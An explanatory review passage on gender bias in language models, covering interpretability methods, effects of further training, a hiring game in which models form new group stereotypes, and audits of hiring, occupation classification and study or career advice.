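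To test whether these vectors affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the direction that best separated male from female words, retrained the classifier to find any remaining gender information, and removed that too. They measured the effect with sentences such as "A janitor is playing the guitar", checking whether the model's representation was closer to that of the same sentence about a man or about a woman. In the fully trained model, repeated removal reduced the average bias from about 0.3 to just above 0.01. Three rounds harmed the model's word prediction only slightly, but further rounds harmed it more. Removal worked less well on the model after only one pass through the training data, when gender information was less concentrated.

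The first round weakened the female associations in the word vectors but strengthened the male ones, while in the sentence test it mainly reduced the male bias. The researchers could not explain this difference. They expect that today's large models went through all these phases for gender, because gendered words are so common in their training text. That is plausible, but a result from an LSTM does not show that a modern model stores information about gender in one place.

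### Tracing gender through a model

Removing a direction from every word vector is a crude intervention. *Causal mediation analysis* tests whether one particular component passes information about gender from an occupation word to a pronoun. The component is often a neuron, a small unit that computes one number from its inputs. Vig and colleagues applied the method to gender bias in GPT-2 in 2020. It works as follows, with invented figures:

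1. Give the model "The nurse said that" and compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Suppose they are 0.12 and 0.60, a ratio of 0.2.
2. Replace "nurse" with "man". The ratio rises to 20, a hundredfold increase called the *total effect*. Record the value of every neuron.
3. Return to the "nurse" sentence, but set one neuron to the value it had for "man". If the ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the *indirect effect* through that neuron is a doubling.
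4. Give the model the "man" sentence with the neuron held at its "nurse" value. If the ratio is now 12, the *direct effect*, which bypasses the neuron, is a sixtyfold increase.
5. Repeat this for other neurons and sentences to find out which neurons consistently have large indirect effects.

The classifier in the LSTM study can show only that a neuron contains gender information, whereas a large indirect effect shows that the model uses it. Van der Wal and colleagues cite this work and a 2021 study by De Cao and colleagues as evidence that a small part of a language model can store gender information or pass it on.

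But the same neurons might also help the model use gender correctly. In the example, the researcher replaces "nurse" with "man", so a neuron with a large indirect effect may simply help the model follow "man" with "he". *GKnow* (2026) therefore separates factual gender, as in "woman" and "she", from stereotypical gender, as in "nurse" and "she". It looks for the *circuit* behind each, meaning the neurons, other components and connections that perform a task together. It also switches neurons off to see what changes. If the two circuits overlap, switching off neurons to weaken a stereotype could also make a model worse at calling a woman "she". This matters for methods that edit neurons to reduce bias, such as the one in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025).

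Names are more relevant to decisions about students than words like "man". *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) used more than 12 million prompts to examine how four large language models encode the gender of first names in sentences about occupations. It found that the gender of a name and the occupation influence each other inside the model. A model may therefore represent "Emily" somewhat differently in a sentence about engineering than in one about nursing. The association can then affect how the model encodes a person before it generates its answer.

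### What further training changes

Developers usually start turning a base model into a chatbot by training it on example answers to users' requests, a stage often called *instruction tuning*. In *preference training*, they then give the model pairs of answers and adjust it to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

These stages substantially changed OLMo 7B's output. The final version and the corpus were both 25 points from an even split, but the final version mostly overrepresented women, whereas the corpus overrepresented men. In architecture and engineering, the gap nearly disappeared after instruction tuning, then grew to 20 points after preference training, apparently in favour of women. Female characters still increased less in occupations stereotypically associated with men than in others. Gadhia and colleagues' study of OLMo 3 also found more women after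 further training, but largely the same occupational stereotypes.

The new training data only partly explain the increase in female characters. Thaler and colleagues found that the gendered words in the example answers for OLMo 7B were 61% male and 39% female, which was more balanced than the corpus but could not by itself produce a female majority. Preference training might, since it rewards the difference between two answers. The preferred answers had a smaller gender imbalance than the rejected ones (12.8% against 20.4%), and repeatedly favouring the more balanced answer could push a model past an even split. For OLMo 3, however, the odds of a female character had already more than doubled after instruction tuning. The tuning examples contained only 7.7% more female than male words and mentioned the selected occupations mostly in connection with men. Gadhia and colleagues concluded that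 neither finding accounts for the increase.

Gadhia and colleagues also measured how much the content of stories varied when the prompt stated the character's gender. In the base model, stories about women varied slightly more than stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. After each stage of further training, stories about men were more varied than in the base model, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. The increase for women was 0.27 after the first stage and not significant after the later ones. The chatbot wrote about women more often when it could choose the character's gender, but when the prompt specified gender, its stories about women varied less than those about men.

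Neither study examined the inside of the models, so the results cannot show whether further training also weakens the internal association. A stronger test would apply causal mediation analysis to the same model before and after each training stage, to see whether the neurons that carry the association have changed or other parts of the model now counteract them. Both studies also used 7-billion-parameter models, so commercial chatbots with different training data may behave differently.

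### Stereotypes that models form from experience

A model can also develop a stereotype that was never in its training data. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. Models filled jobs in a fictional city over 40 rounds. Each round offered one vacancy and four applicants, one from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The model chose an applicant and was then told whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model was not told this.

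Suppose a model hires a Tufa as a doctor and the hire succeeds. It chooses a Tufa for the next similar job, and that probably succeeds too. It gets no evidence that a Weki would have done equally well. Since all applicants are equally good, repeating the choice works as well as any other, and the results give the model no reason to try another group.

The researchers sorted the jobs into four types and measured how concentrated each group became in particular types. Their index is 0 if every group is spread evenly over the four types, 1 if each group is split equally between two, and 2 if each group is confined to one. Random hiring scored 0.25, because 40 random choices rarely divide evenly. Human players scored 0.84 and the leading models of the time averaged 1.39, with OpenAI's o3 at 1.83. Newer and larger models segregated the groups more than their predecessors did, although they did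 better on a standard bias test of single questions.

The groups usually ended up in different jobs from one run to the next, which suggests that the models learned the pattern during the game and did not start with a preference for certain names. But Claude Sonnet 4's pattern varied much less between runs when it answered without writing out its reasoning, so a prior preference for certain names or positions in the list may have contributed to its high score of 1.79.

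The game's high success rate encouraged models to repeat their choices, and most models segregated the groups less when only 10% of hires succeeded. When each group really was best at a different type of job, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group only 26.3% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. In a similar game about resettling refugees, adding relevant details about each person (age and education) reduced the average index by 0.70, while adding irrelevant ones (hair colour and tattoo shape) reduced it by 0.42. Some models still relied on the group even when they had the relevant details. Telling models to value diversity as well as success had the largest effect, and brought most of them below the score for random hiring.

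The study shows that a model can form a group stereotype that is not in its training data, provided it makes repeated decisions and retains the results. None of the groups was a gender, so the study does not show that models invent new stereotypes about men and women. A chatbot that advises each student in a separate conversation does not meet these conditions, but a placement assistant that records the outcomes of its earlier choices might. If the assistant puts mostly boys in advanced mathematics and most of them pass, it will have plenty of evidence that boys succeed there and little about whether girls would.

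## How an association changes a decision: theory and tests on real biographies

A model can associate engineering with men and still treat Emily and Jack alike when they apply for an engineering course. The association affects Emily only if something in her application signals her gender and the model's answer depends on that signal. This can happen in several ways, and more than one can affect the same decision.

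### Routes from association to decision

An association can change a decision most directly through an explicit gender cue, such as the ending of a German job title. A male author is an "Autor" and a female author an "Autorin". In *Mind the Gap*, Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter gave both forms of 39 job titles to five models that turn text into vectors. For each form, the system suggested the five official occupation codes, out of 1,286, whose reference texts had the most similar vectors. The two lists differed by at least one code in 54% to 82% of the pairs, depending on the model and the reference texts. For example, "Autor" led to composer and publishing manager, while "Autorin" led to editor and notary.

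A list can differ without being worse. With OpenAI's model, the list included the correct code more often for feminine titles, by up to 18 percentage points, or about seven of 39 titles. Three of the other models had small gaps that changed direction depending on the reference texts, and these gaps could be due to chance.

A proxy for gender, such as a sport mentioned on an application, can have the same effect even without an explicit gender cue, so removing names does not rule out this effect.

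A model can also fill in missing information with a group average. If Emily's application contains no mathematics mark, the model may estimate her mathematical ability from the average for girls, or from a stereotype about them.

Many decisions then apply a cut-off, so a borderline student can lose her place over a single point, although the same difference would not matter to a student far above the pass mark. Students often face several decisions in a row, such as course placement, a recommendation and admission, so small gaps can add up.

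### Filling in missing information

A simple way to combine evidence about a person with information about a group is a weighted average:

estimate = *w* × individual evidence + (1 − *w*) × group average

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and should be higher when the evidence is more reliable. Suppose Emily and Jack both score 80 on a mathematics test, and the group averages are 60 for boys and 50 for girls. The arithmetic is the same whether these averages come from past results or from a stereotype.

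If the test is short and unreliable, *w* might be 0.2. Jack's estimate is then 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 64, and Emily's is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 50 = 56. If the course requires an estimate of at least 60, Jack gets in and Emily does not, although they have the same mark. With *w* = 0.9, both get in.

| Weight on the evidence | Jack's estimate | Emily's estimate | Mark a boy needs | Mark a girl needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
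| 0.2 | 64 | 56 | 60 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 78 | 77 | 60 | 61.1 |

When the weight is 0.2, a boy with any mark from 60 to 99 is admitted and a girl with the same mark is rejected. When the weight is 0.9, this happens only for marks between 60 and 61.1. The number of girls who lose a place therefore depends on how many have marks in the affected range, as well as on the size of the gap.

The weight *w* that minimizes the average squared error is the variance of ability within the group divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the test's random error. If the standard deviation is 10 points for ability and 20 for the error, *w* is 10²/(10² + 20²) = 0.2. Averaging 36 such tests with independent errors reduces the error's standard deviation to 20/√36, or 3.3 points, and raises *w* to 0.9.

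A group average improves a guess when little else is available, so a language model trained to make good guesses may produce the same pattern, even if it does not calculate anything like this. If it does produce the pattern, the gap between Emily and Jack should be (1 − *w*) times the difference between the group averages, and should shrink as the model receives more relevant information about them.

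### Statistical and taste-based discrimination

Economists call this pattern *statistical discrimination*. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Kenneth Arrow and Edmund Phelps, who argued in the early 1970s that employers with limited information about workers' ability rely on easily observed characteristics such as gender. Gary Becker had described a different mechanism in 1957, *taste-based discrimination*, in which employers prefer some kinds of worker and regard dealing with others as a cost.

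Better information reduces statistical discrimination but not taste-based discrimination. Suppose a model also subtracted 3 points from every girl's estimate, whatever her marks. The gap between Jack and Emily would then be 11 points at *w* = 0.2 and 4 points at *w* = 0.9, because the statistical part would fall from 8 points to 1 while the 3-point penalty stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues used this difference to separate the two in language models. They took 300 real CVs from healthcare, finance and construction, removed signs of gender, and made three versions of each, one with "Gender: Male" added, one with "Gender: Female" and one with neither. Ten models from 2023 and 2024 scored every version from 0 to 10. They then repeated the test with only about 10%, 40% or 60% of each CV. If the models were using gender to fill in missing information, the gap in scores should have been largest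 for the shortest CVs.

All ten models ranked the female versions higher on average. In eight, the gap between the male and female versions did not change significantly with the length of the CV, so the researchers classed any bias in those models as taste-based. In Claude 3 Sonnet, women's advantage shrank as CVs got longer, as expected under statistical discrimination, while in Llama 3 8B it grew. The method can detect a dependence on length, because when the researchers varied the applicant's employment status or distance from work instead of gender, the size of GPT-4o's bias clearly depended on how much of the CV it received.

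A constant gap could have causes other than something like an employer's distaste. Further training that taught the model to score women slightly higher in every case would produce the same result, and so would a stereotype that the extra text did not contradict. Because the researchers ran about a hundred tests, they also set a strict significance threshold of 0.0005, and could have missed modest changes. An audit of school counselling, discussed later with other judgements about students, also varied how much information the model received.

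### Predicting occupations from real biographies

Adding a gender label to a CV does not reproduce the other ways in which men's and women's CVs differ. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) kept those differences by using biographies that were already online. The researchers searched web pages collected between 2014 and 2018 for lines that began with a name and an occupation, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They collected 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, with a median length of about 72 words, and inferred gender from the pronouns.

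They then removed each biography's opening sentence, which gives the occupation, and trained three classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. The simplest used only which words occurred in the biography. Another averaged the vectors of those words, and the third was a neural network that processed the words in order. All three are much simpler than a modern chatbot. The researchers trained them on 65% of the biographies and tested them on another 25%, or 99,335 people.

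Because the true occupations were known, the researchers could calculate true positive rates, which is impossible in most audits. The word-list classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons. Across the other occupations as well, the higher the share of women, the better the classifiers recognised women relative to men.

To isolate the effect of explicit gender cues, the researchers deleted first names and swapped pronouns and titles, changing "she" to "he" and "Mr" to "Ms". They also retrained the classifiers on biographies without these cues. The correlations in the table are between women's share of an occupation and the gap in true positive rates (women's rate minus men's).

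| Classifier | Predictions that changed when cues were swapped | Correlation with cues present | Correlation with cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 5.5% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word vectors | 12.2% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Some of the changed predictions followed familiar stereotypes. Of the female rappers whom the word-list classifier labelled correctly only after the swap to male pronouns, it had originally labelled 14.7% as models. Of the female surgeons it labelled correctly only after the swap, it had originally labelled 4.8% as professors and 3.8% as physicians. The errors for men sometimes gave them a more prestigious occupation. Of the male paralegals it labelled correctly only with female pronouns, it had originally labelled 7.1% as attorneys. Mistaking a surgeon for a professor and a paralegal for an attorney count as the same kind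 of error in a true positive rate, though they could have very different consequences.

Removing the cues reduced the gaps and hardly affected overall accuracy, so in this case there was little conflict between accuracy and equal treatment. But some occupations still had large gaps, and the correlations remained above 0.7. (A correlation measures how closely the gaps follow the gender balance of the occupations, so the fall from 0.85 to 0.74 does not show how much smaller the gaps became.)

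Removing the gender cues still left information about gender in the biographies. The researchers took a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, removed the cues and trained new classifiers to predict gender. The word-list classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The most informative words for the neural network were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". Other words had weaker correlations with gender, but there were too many to delete.

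The neural network for occupations also appeared to use these proxies. It gives each word an attention weight, which indicates how much the word contributes to the prediction. When explicit cues were removed, it gave "women" more weight in every occupation. Deleting the word and checking whether the prediction changed would have been a stronger test. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that men and women in the same occupation may have different specialisations, so some of the remaining gap could reflect differences in their work, although a surgeon whom a recruiter's software fails to recognise is missing from the search results whatever the cause.

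### How gaps compound

Suppose a recruiter uses a classifier to find surgeons online. Of the 1,000 surgeons there, 150 (15%) are women. The classifier's true positive rate is 0.70 for women and 0.80 for men.

- The classifier correctly identifies 150 × 0.70 = 105 women.
- It correctly identifies 850 × 0.80 = 680 men.
- Women's share of the surgeons it identifies is 105/(105 + 680) = 13.4%.

The classifier makes the existing imbalance worse, an effect that De-Arteaga and colleagues call *compounding*. They prove that this always happens when the minority gender also has the lower true positive rate. Before classification, the ratio of women to men is 150 to 850, or 0.176. The classifier multiplies this ratio by the women's true positive rate divided by the men's, 0.70/0.80 or 0.875, which reduces it whatever the starting share. In their data, women were 14.6% of surgeons but 11.6% of the surgeons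 the word-list classifier correctly identified.

This result covers only people whom the classifier identifies correctly. The recruiter's list will also include people who are not surgeons, and the gender balance among them could differ.

If the people selected in one round become the candidates for the next, women's share shrinks each time. With the same two rates, it would fall to 11.9% after a second round, 10.6% after a third and 4.4% after a tenth. The researchers simulated ten rounds with the neural network's results and let the gap in true positive rates grow as women's share fell, in line with the pattern across occupations. Each fall in the share therefore contributed to the next.

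These calculations assume that each round makes new errors. A classifier that read the same biographies twice would accept the same people both times, so the second reading would do no further harm. A student's path through education is more like the simulation, because placement, recommendation and admission usually involve different people, systems and documents. If each decision had a true positive rate of 0.70 for girls and 0.80 for boys, and the errors were independent, 34% of capable girls and 51% of capable boys would get through all three.

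### Does a stronger association predict a more biased decision?

The word-list classifier used no pre-trained word vectors, yet its gaps followed the gender balance of occupations as closely as the other two classifiers' gaps did. The biographies it trained on were enough to produce the pattern. Testing a model's associations before it learns a task could therefore miss much of the bias in its later decisions.

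Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, used hundreds of trained models to test whether stronger associations in word vectors go with larger differences in error rates between groups. They measured the associations in a set of vectors with the WEAT, then trained a system on those vectors and compared its error rates across groups. The systems either worked out whom a pronoun referred to or detected hate speech on Twitter. The researchers repeatedly strengthened or weakened the associations by removing selected sentences from the training text or by adjusting the finished vectors.

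No relationship held across all the conditions. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation in the pronoun task, where the WEAT and the WinoBias test sentences both concerned gender and careers. Even this appeared only with word2vec, one of the two kinds of word vector. The other kind, fastText, builds a word's vector partly from fragments that the word shares with others, so changing one word's associations has less predictable effects. On one measure of English hate-speech detection, the correlation was positive when the researchers adjusted the finished vectors and negative when they changed the training text.

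Part of the problem was that the two tests often measured different things. A score for how closely women are linked with the arts has no obvious bearing on whether a system recognises abuse directed at women. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with association tests built from the same words as the tasks. The correlations were moderate to high for the pronoun task but still weak or absent for hate speech. Earlier researchers had found strong correlations when they measured associations on the same dataset as the task. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) measured the associations on WinoBias instead, and the strong correlations disappeared. The association score then accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the task's bias.

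#### What happens after training on a task

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested the language model RoBERTa on the biographies from *Bias in Bios*. They first measured how strongly RoBERTa linked each of the 28 occupations with "she" or "he" in sentences such as "she is a surgeon". They then trained it to predict occupations from biographies without names or pronouns.

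RoBERTa's original associations seem to have carried over very little into its decisions. Across the occupations, they had a correlation of 0.43 with the later gaps in true positive rates, but the gaps barely changed when the researchers altered the associations before training the model on the biographies. A version that started from random values, with no pre-training, had nearly the same pattern of gaps as the ordinary version (a correlation of 0.93). After a debiasing procedure had weakened the original associations, the classifier still recognised male surgeons at 1.3 times the rate of female surgeons.

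The correlation of 0.43 probably arose because RoBERTa's original training corpus and the biographies contain similar stereotypes. This explanation is supported by a regression in which a 10% increase in the share of women's biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5% increase in women's true positive rate relative to men's. A change in RoBERTa's association about as large as the one debiasing made for "nurse" went with a difference of only 0.5%. However, balancing the numbers of men and women in the training biographies also left the gaps almost unchanged, so the share of women partly reflected other differences in the text.

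RoBERTa learned its task from hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, so it had many chances to pick up new associations. A general chatbot that answers a question about a student has had no such training, and must rely more on what it learned earlier. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* examined models that users adapt only through the wording of the prompt. Contrary to the earlier work on further training, it reports that bias in pre-trained models, including Mistral, carries over to the prompted models.

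#### Chatbots that associate and then decide

The strongest evidence that a chatbot's associations help predict its decisions comes from *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about gender, race, religion and health. In the association test, they gave each model a list of words and asked it to write one of two group labels, such as "girl" or "boy", next to each word.

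In one example, GPT-4 wrote "boy" or "girl" next to seven science subjects and seven arts and humanities subjects. It labelled physics, engineering, mathematics and two other sciences "boy", and five of the arts and humanities subjects "girl". The bias score is the share of "girl" words that fit the stereotype plus the share of "boy" words that do, minus 1. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that every word fits the stereotype. Here the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

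In the decision test, the model wrote short profiles of two people and assigned each a task. For example, GPT-4 tended to have Julia lead a workshop on weddings and Ben one on management. To relate the two tests, the researchers had GPT-4 complete both in a single prompt, many times. For each increase of 1 in the association score, the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group were 2.68 times as high. If the probability of such a decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% at a score of 1.

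This relationship is weaker evidence than it appears, because GPT-4 made the decision just after writing out its associations and may have followed its own list. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decision also used the same ideas as the list. They matched the tests deliberately because mismatched ones had obscured the relationship in earlier studies. The link was less clear across models. Larger models generally had stronger associations, but decision bias did not appear to depend on size.

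GPT-4's decisions were less biased when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no. It approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time. When a model must instead give one subject to a girl and the other to a boy, it can't approve both subjects for her, so even a slight preference can determine the answer.

#### A test with full evidence

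*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured associations and decisions separately in eight more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. It used Chilean surnames as a cue for social class, so it is only indirect evidence about gender. In the association test, each model received only a surname and divided 100 points among universities or types of school of different status. In the decision test, each model scored invented candidates for university places, research fellowships, jobs and legal aid. Each profile had four relevant pieces of evidence and stayed the same when the surname changed.

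Seven of the eight models gave significantly more high-status points to surnames typical of the elite than to common ones, by 7 to 62 points. The eighth showed a similar but non-significant difference. The surname's effect on decisions was close to zero in most models, and in five of them the study ruled out an effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, at 62 points, but its scores for candidates with elite and common surnames differed by only 0.01 points.

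Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20. With so few models, this is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The decisions also showed little bias for any association to predict, so the near-zero effects on decisions are better evidence than the correlation.

The study also illustrates why a model's refusal to stereotype is a poor test of whether it has an association. When allowed to answer that a surname was not enough to infer status, four of the eight models always did, but three of those four showed a significant association when they had to divide the points.

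#### Why the answers differ

The four main studies asked whether association predicts decision in different senses.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What the decision could draw on | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | Altered versions of word vectors | Training examples for the task | Unreliable |
| Steed and colleagues | Occupations, and altered versions of one model | Many labelled biographies | Mostly due to the biographies |
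| Bai and colleagues | Repeated answers from GPT-4 | Short profiles written by the model | Clear |
| Abdullah X | Eight models | Four relevant facts per candidate | None detected |

A link between association and decision within one model may not hold across models. Suppose GPT-4 is most likely to give Ben the management workshop when it has also linked men with management. Another model could have a stronger average association but make fairer decisions because it follows instructions to ignore gender.

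The weighting formula may also explain why the two studies got different results. In the surname study, the models had enough evidence to judge each candidate, so *w* was probably close to 1 and the association added little. The profiles of Julia and Ben gave no strong reason to prefer either for a workshop, so *w* was near 0. But the studies also differ in their models, cues and questions. A direct test would give the same models the same students, remove the relevant evidence step by step, and check whether the association becomes a better predictor of the decision.

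An association test can help researchers choose which decisions to audit, but a decision still needs an audit even if the score is good. In the re-analysis of the pronoun task, where the correlation was strongest, word vectors with a WEAT score of zero still produced an accuracy gap of about 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences.

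## Audits of advice on what to study and which career to choose

Researchers cannot calculate error rates for this advice in the way that De-Arteaga and colleagues did for biographies of surgeons, because nobody knows which degree would suit a student who has not chosen one yet. They rely on audits instead. An auditor sends male and female versions of a request to the model many times, because its answers vary, and sorts the answers into categories such as engineering or education. The auditor then compares how often each category appears, or how high it ranks, for each gender. A version with no gender cue helps to show whether the cue changes the advice given to girls, to boys or to both.

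Giving a model the same prompt a thousand times measures precisely how it responds to that prompt, but the result may not hold for a different wording. Broad categories can also hide gender differences. An audit that counts medicine and nursing as one field will miss a model that recommends medicine to boys and nursing to girls.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), an early audit, collected ChatGPT's lists of ten career suggestions for girls and boys in English, Danish, Catalan and Hindi. Boys received more suggestions in technology and engineering in all four languages, and girls received more in the arts and writing. Later audits have tested subtler gender cues, more models and students who reveal more about themselves.

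### Changing only the endings of Italian words

In Italian, an undecided male student calls himself "indeciso" and a female student calls herself "indecisa". In *Beyond Names*, Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested whether such endings alone change a chatbot's advice. They asked eleven commercial models from 2024 and 2025, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to recommend five degree courses. The prompts stated that the student did not know where to start, but gave no marks or interests. Some prompts used masculine forms, some used feminine forms, and others used the asterisk or schwa that some Italians write to avoid marking gender.

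The researchers assigned each recommended course to one of Italy's 14 official disciplinary sectors, seven of which the education ministry counts as STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). They then gave each list a score:

STEM score = 5*s*₁ + 4*s*₂ + 3*s*₃ + 2*s*₄ + 1*s*₅

Here *s*₁ is 1 if the first course on the list is a STEM course and 0 otherwise, and so on down the list. The score runs from 0 to 15, and earlier courses count for more because students are more likely to notice them. The table gives the scores for two answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that biotechnology belongs to the biology sector.

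| Weight | Masculine prompt | Points | Feminine prompt | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Computer engineering | 5 | Computer engineering | 5 |
| 4 | Economics and management | 0 | Economics and management | 0 |
| 3 | Medicine and surgery | 0 | Nursing | 0 |
| 2 | Communication sciences | 0 | Language mediation | 0 |
| 1 | Biotechnology | 1 | Psychology | 0 |
| | **Total** | **6** | **Total** | **5** |

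Three of the five courses differ, but the scores are only one point apart. The ministry does not count medicine as STEM, so replacing medicine with nursing leaves the score unchanged. Both courses are presumably in the same medical sector, so the study's other measures would not reflect the change either, even though doctors and nurses have very different training and pay.

To compare whole sets of lists, Benedetto and colleagues used the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average number of points by which the scores in one set would have to change to match the scores in the other. If two masculine lists score 6 and 8 and two feminine lists score 5 and 7, the distance is 1.

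Across all models and prompts without names, the distance between masculine and feminine lists was 1.20 points. Part of this distance came from the about 7% of feminine lists that scored 0 or 1, meaning that they contained almost no STEM courses. The lowest scores for the other prompts were typically around 4. Engineering fell in the feminine lists of nearly all the models, and political and social sciences rose in all but GPT-3.5's.

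The average of 1.20 combines three ways of asking, and they gave very different results.

| Wording | Masculine and feminine | Masculine and no gender | Feminine and no gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a student" | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| "You are a student" | 2.62 | 0.26 | 2.36 |
| "My son" or "my daughter" | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| All prompts | 1.20 | 0.36 | 0.86 |

Most of the headline figure comes from the second wording, in which the model plays the student. Those prompts also ask which courses "you" are considering, while the others ask which courses the student should consider. A model could answer the "you" question by predicting what a typical young woman is considering, and an accurate prediction would differ by gender. Benedetto and colleagues interpret the difference between the two wordings as a sign that further training has suppressed the bias in responses to ordinary requests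 without removing the underlying association. They may be right, but the figure closest to what a student would experience is 0.50 points out of 15.

Even so, the first-person lists differed more in their subjects than the STEM score suggests. The researchers also compared lists along the axis on which they varied most, which depended mainly on the positions of engineering and of political and social sciences. On this axis, the first-person masculine and feminine lists were 1.05 apart, but the masculine lists were only 0.16 from those with no gender cue, so the models seem to have treated a man as the default student. Lists for the asterisk and schwa forms were close to the feminine ones, at a distance of 0.22. These spellings may not be neutral cues, since a model could associate the people who use them with the social sciences.

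The masculine form was not always the default. When the question gave no gender cue, the lists' STEM scores were closer to those for a daughter than to those for a son. However, that question asked about "una persona", which is grammatically feminine whoever it refers to, and this may have made its lists more like the feminine ones.

#### Names and newer models

The researchers repeated the test with common names such as Sofia and Leonardo. The distance on the STEM score rose from 1.20 to 1.73, so the gendered endings alone had produced 69% of the distance found with names. The share was 76% on the main subject axis and 61% on a second axis. An Italian school that deleted names from students' questions would therefore leave most of the measured difference in place unless it also changed the gendered endings.

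Newer models were not consistently less biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite treated the groups more alike than the two Gemini 1.5 models did, but Claude 4 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-3.5, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, was among the least biased in its choice of subjects. Smaller models mostly had larger gaps between groups than bigger models from the same company. Benedetto and colleagues did not test the largest models or those that reason before answering. They also did not compare the models with human counsellors, so the study cannot show whether a girl would get less stereotyped advice at school.

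### From a belief about empathy to a choice of degree

A model might steer women towards nursing because it links nursing with women directly, or because it links women with empathy and empathy with nursing. Dai, Ma and Wu investigated the second possibility in *LLMs Amplify Gendered Empathy Stereotypes and Influence Major and Career Recommendations* (2026), which they first released as a preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Empathic Gender Stereotypes* (2025).

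In the first part of one study, 626 Chinese and Western adults and six models, including GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models and Baidu's ERNIE-Bot, were given 12 one-sentence stories. In one story, the main character gets upset when someone else cries. The adults and the models had to guess whether the character was a man or a woman. The adults chose "woman" 55% of the time and the models 91%.

This comparison probably exaggerates how much stronger the stereotype is in the models than in people. The human figure averages over people who disagree, whereas each model answered the same questions 100 times in each language. A model with a mild but consistent lean towards "woman" could give that answer nearly every time. Still, a user who asks such a question will get the stereotyped answer more reliably from these models than from a randomly chosen person.

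#### Ranking majors and careers

For the advice test, Dai and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek's chat model rate 85 university majors and 80 careers for how much empathy they require and how attractive they are. They selected eight majors that need a lot of empathy, such as nursing, clinical medicine, education and psychology, and eight that need little, such as physics, automation and mining engineering. The two groups were rated similarly attractive, so a preference for well-paid fields could not easily explain a difference between them. They chose 16 careers in the same way.

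In the short prompt, a high school student, described as male, female or of unspecified gender, felt uncertain about what to study and asked the model to rank the 16 majors. Each model answered 100 times for each gender in English and in Chinese. The table gives the odds that a field ranked above any given position, divided by the same odds when the student's gender was unspecified. A value above 1 means the models recommended the field more strongly when the gender was stated.

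| Task and language | High empathy, female | High empathy, male | Low empathy, female | Low empathy, male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majors, English | 1.19 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 2.86 |
| Majors, Chinese | 2.70 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| Careers, English | 1.82 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 3.57 |
| Careers, Chinese | 2.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.17 |

Suppose a high-empathy major has a 50% chance of reaching the top half of the English ranking when the student's gender is unspecified. The chance would be 54% for a female student and 22% for a male one. All 16 values are in the direction the stereotype predicts, but they are not independent findings, because low-empathy majors must fall in a ranking if high-empathy ones rise.

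In English, describing the student as male changed the ranking of majors much more than describing them as female. The default therefore resembled the advice for women, whereas in the Italian audit it usually resembled the advice for men. An audit that compared only women with the default would have found a modest bias in English and missed that the models steered men away from nursing and education.

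The regression behind the table also shows that, in English, the models on average ranked high-empathy majors above low-empathy ones for all three groups of students, though only slightly for men. The odds ratio was about 23 for women, 14 for students of unspecified gender and 1.4 for men. For careers, the models ranked low-empathy options above high-empathy ones when advising men.

#### Does the belief about empathy cause the advice?

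The experiment shows that models link women with empathy and recommend empathetic fields to them, but not that the link causes the recommendations. Women are the majority in most of the high-empathy fields on the list, such as nursing and education, and men dominate most of the low-empathy ones. A model that had learned only which fields have more women could have produced the same rankings.

Dai and colleagues also found that the models rated majors requiring more empathy as more suitable for women, by 0.34 points on a 100-point scale for each additional point of empathy. There was no significant relationship for men. They conclude that the models considered high-empathy majors suitable only for women, but this overstates the result, because ratings for men did not fall as the need for empathy rose.

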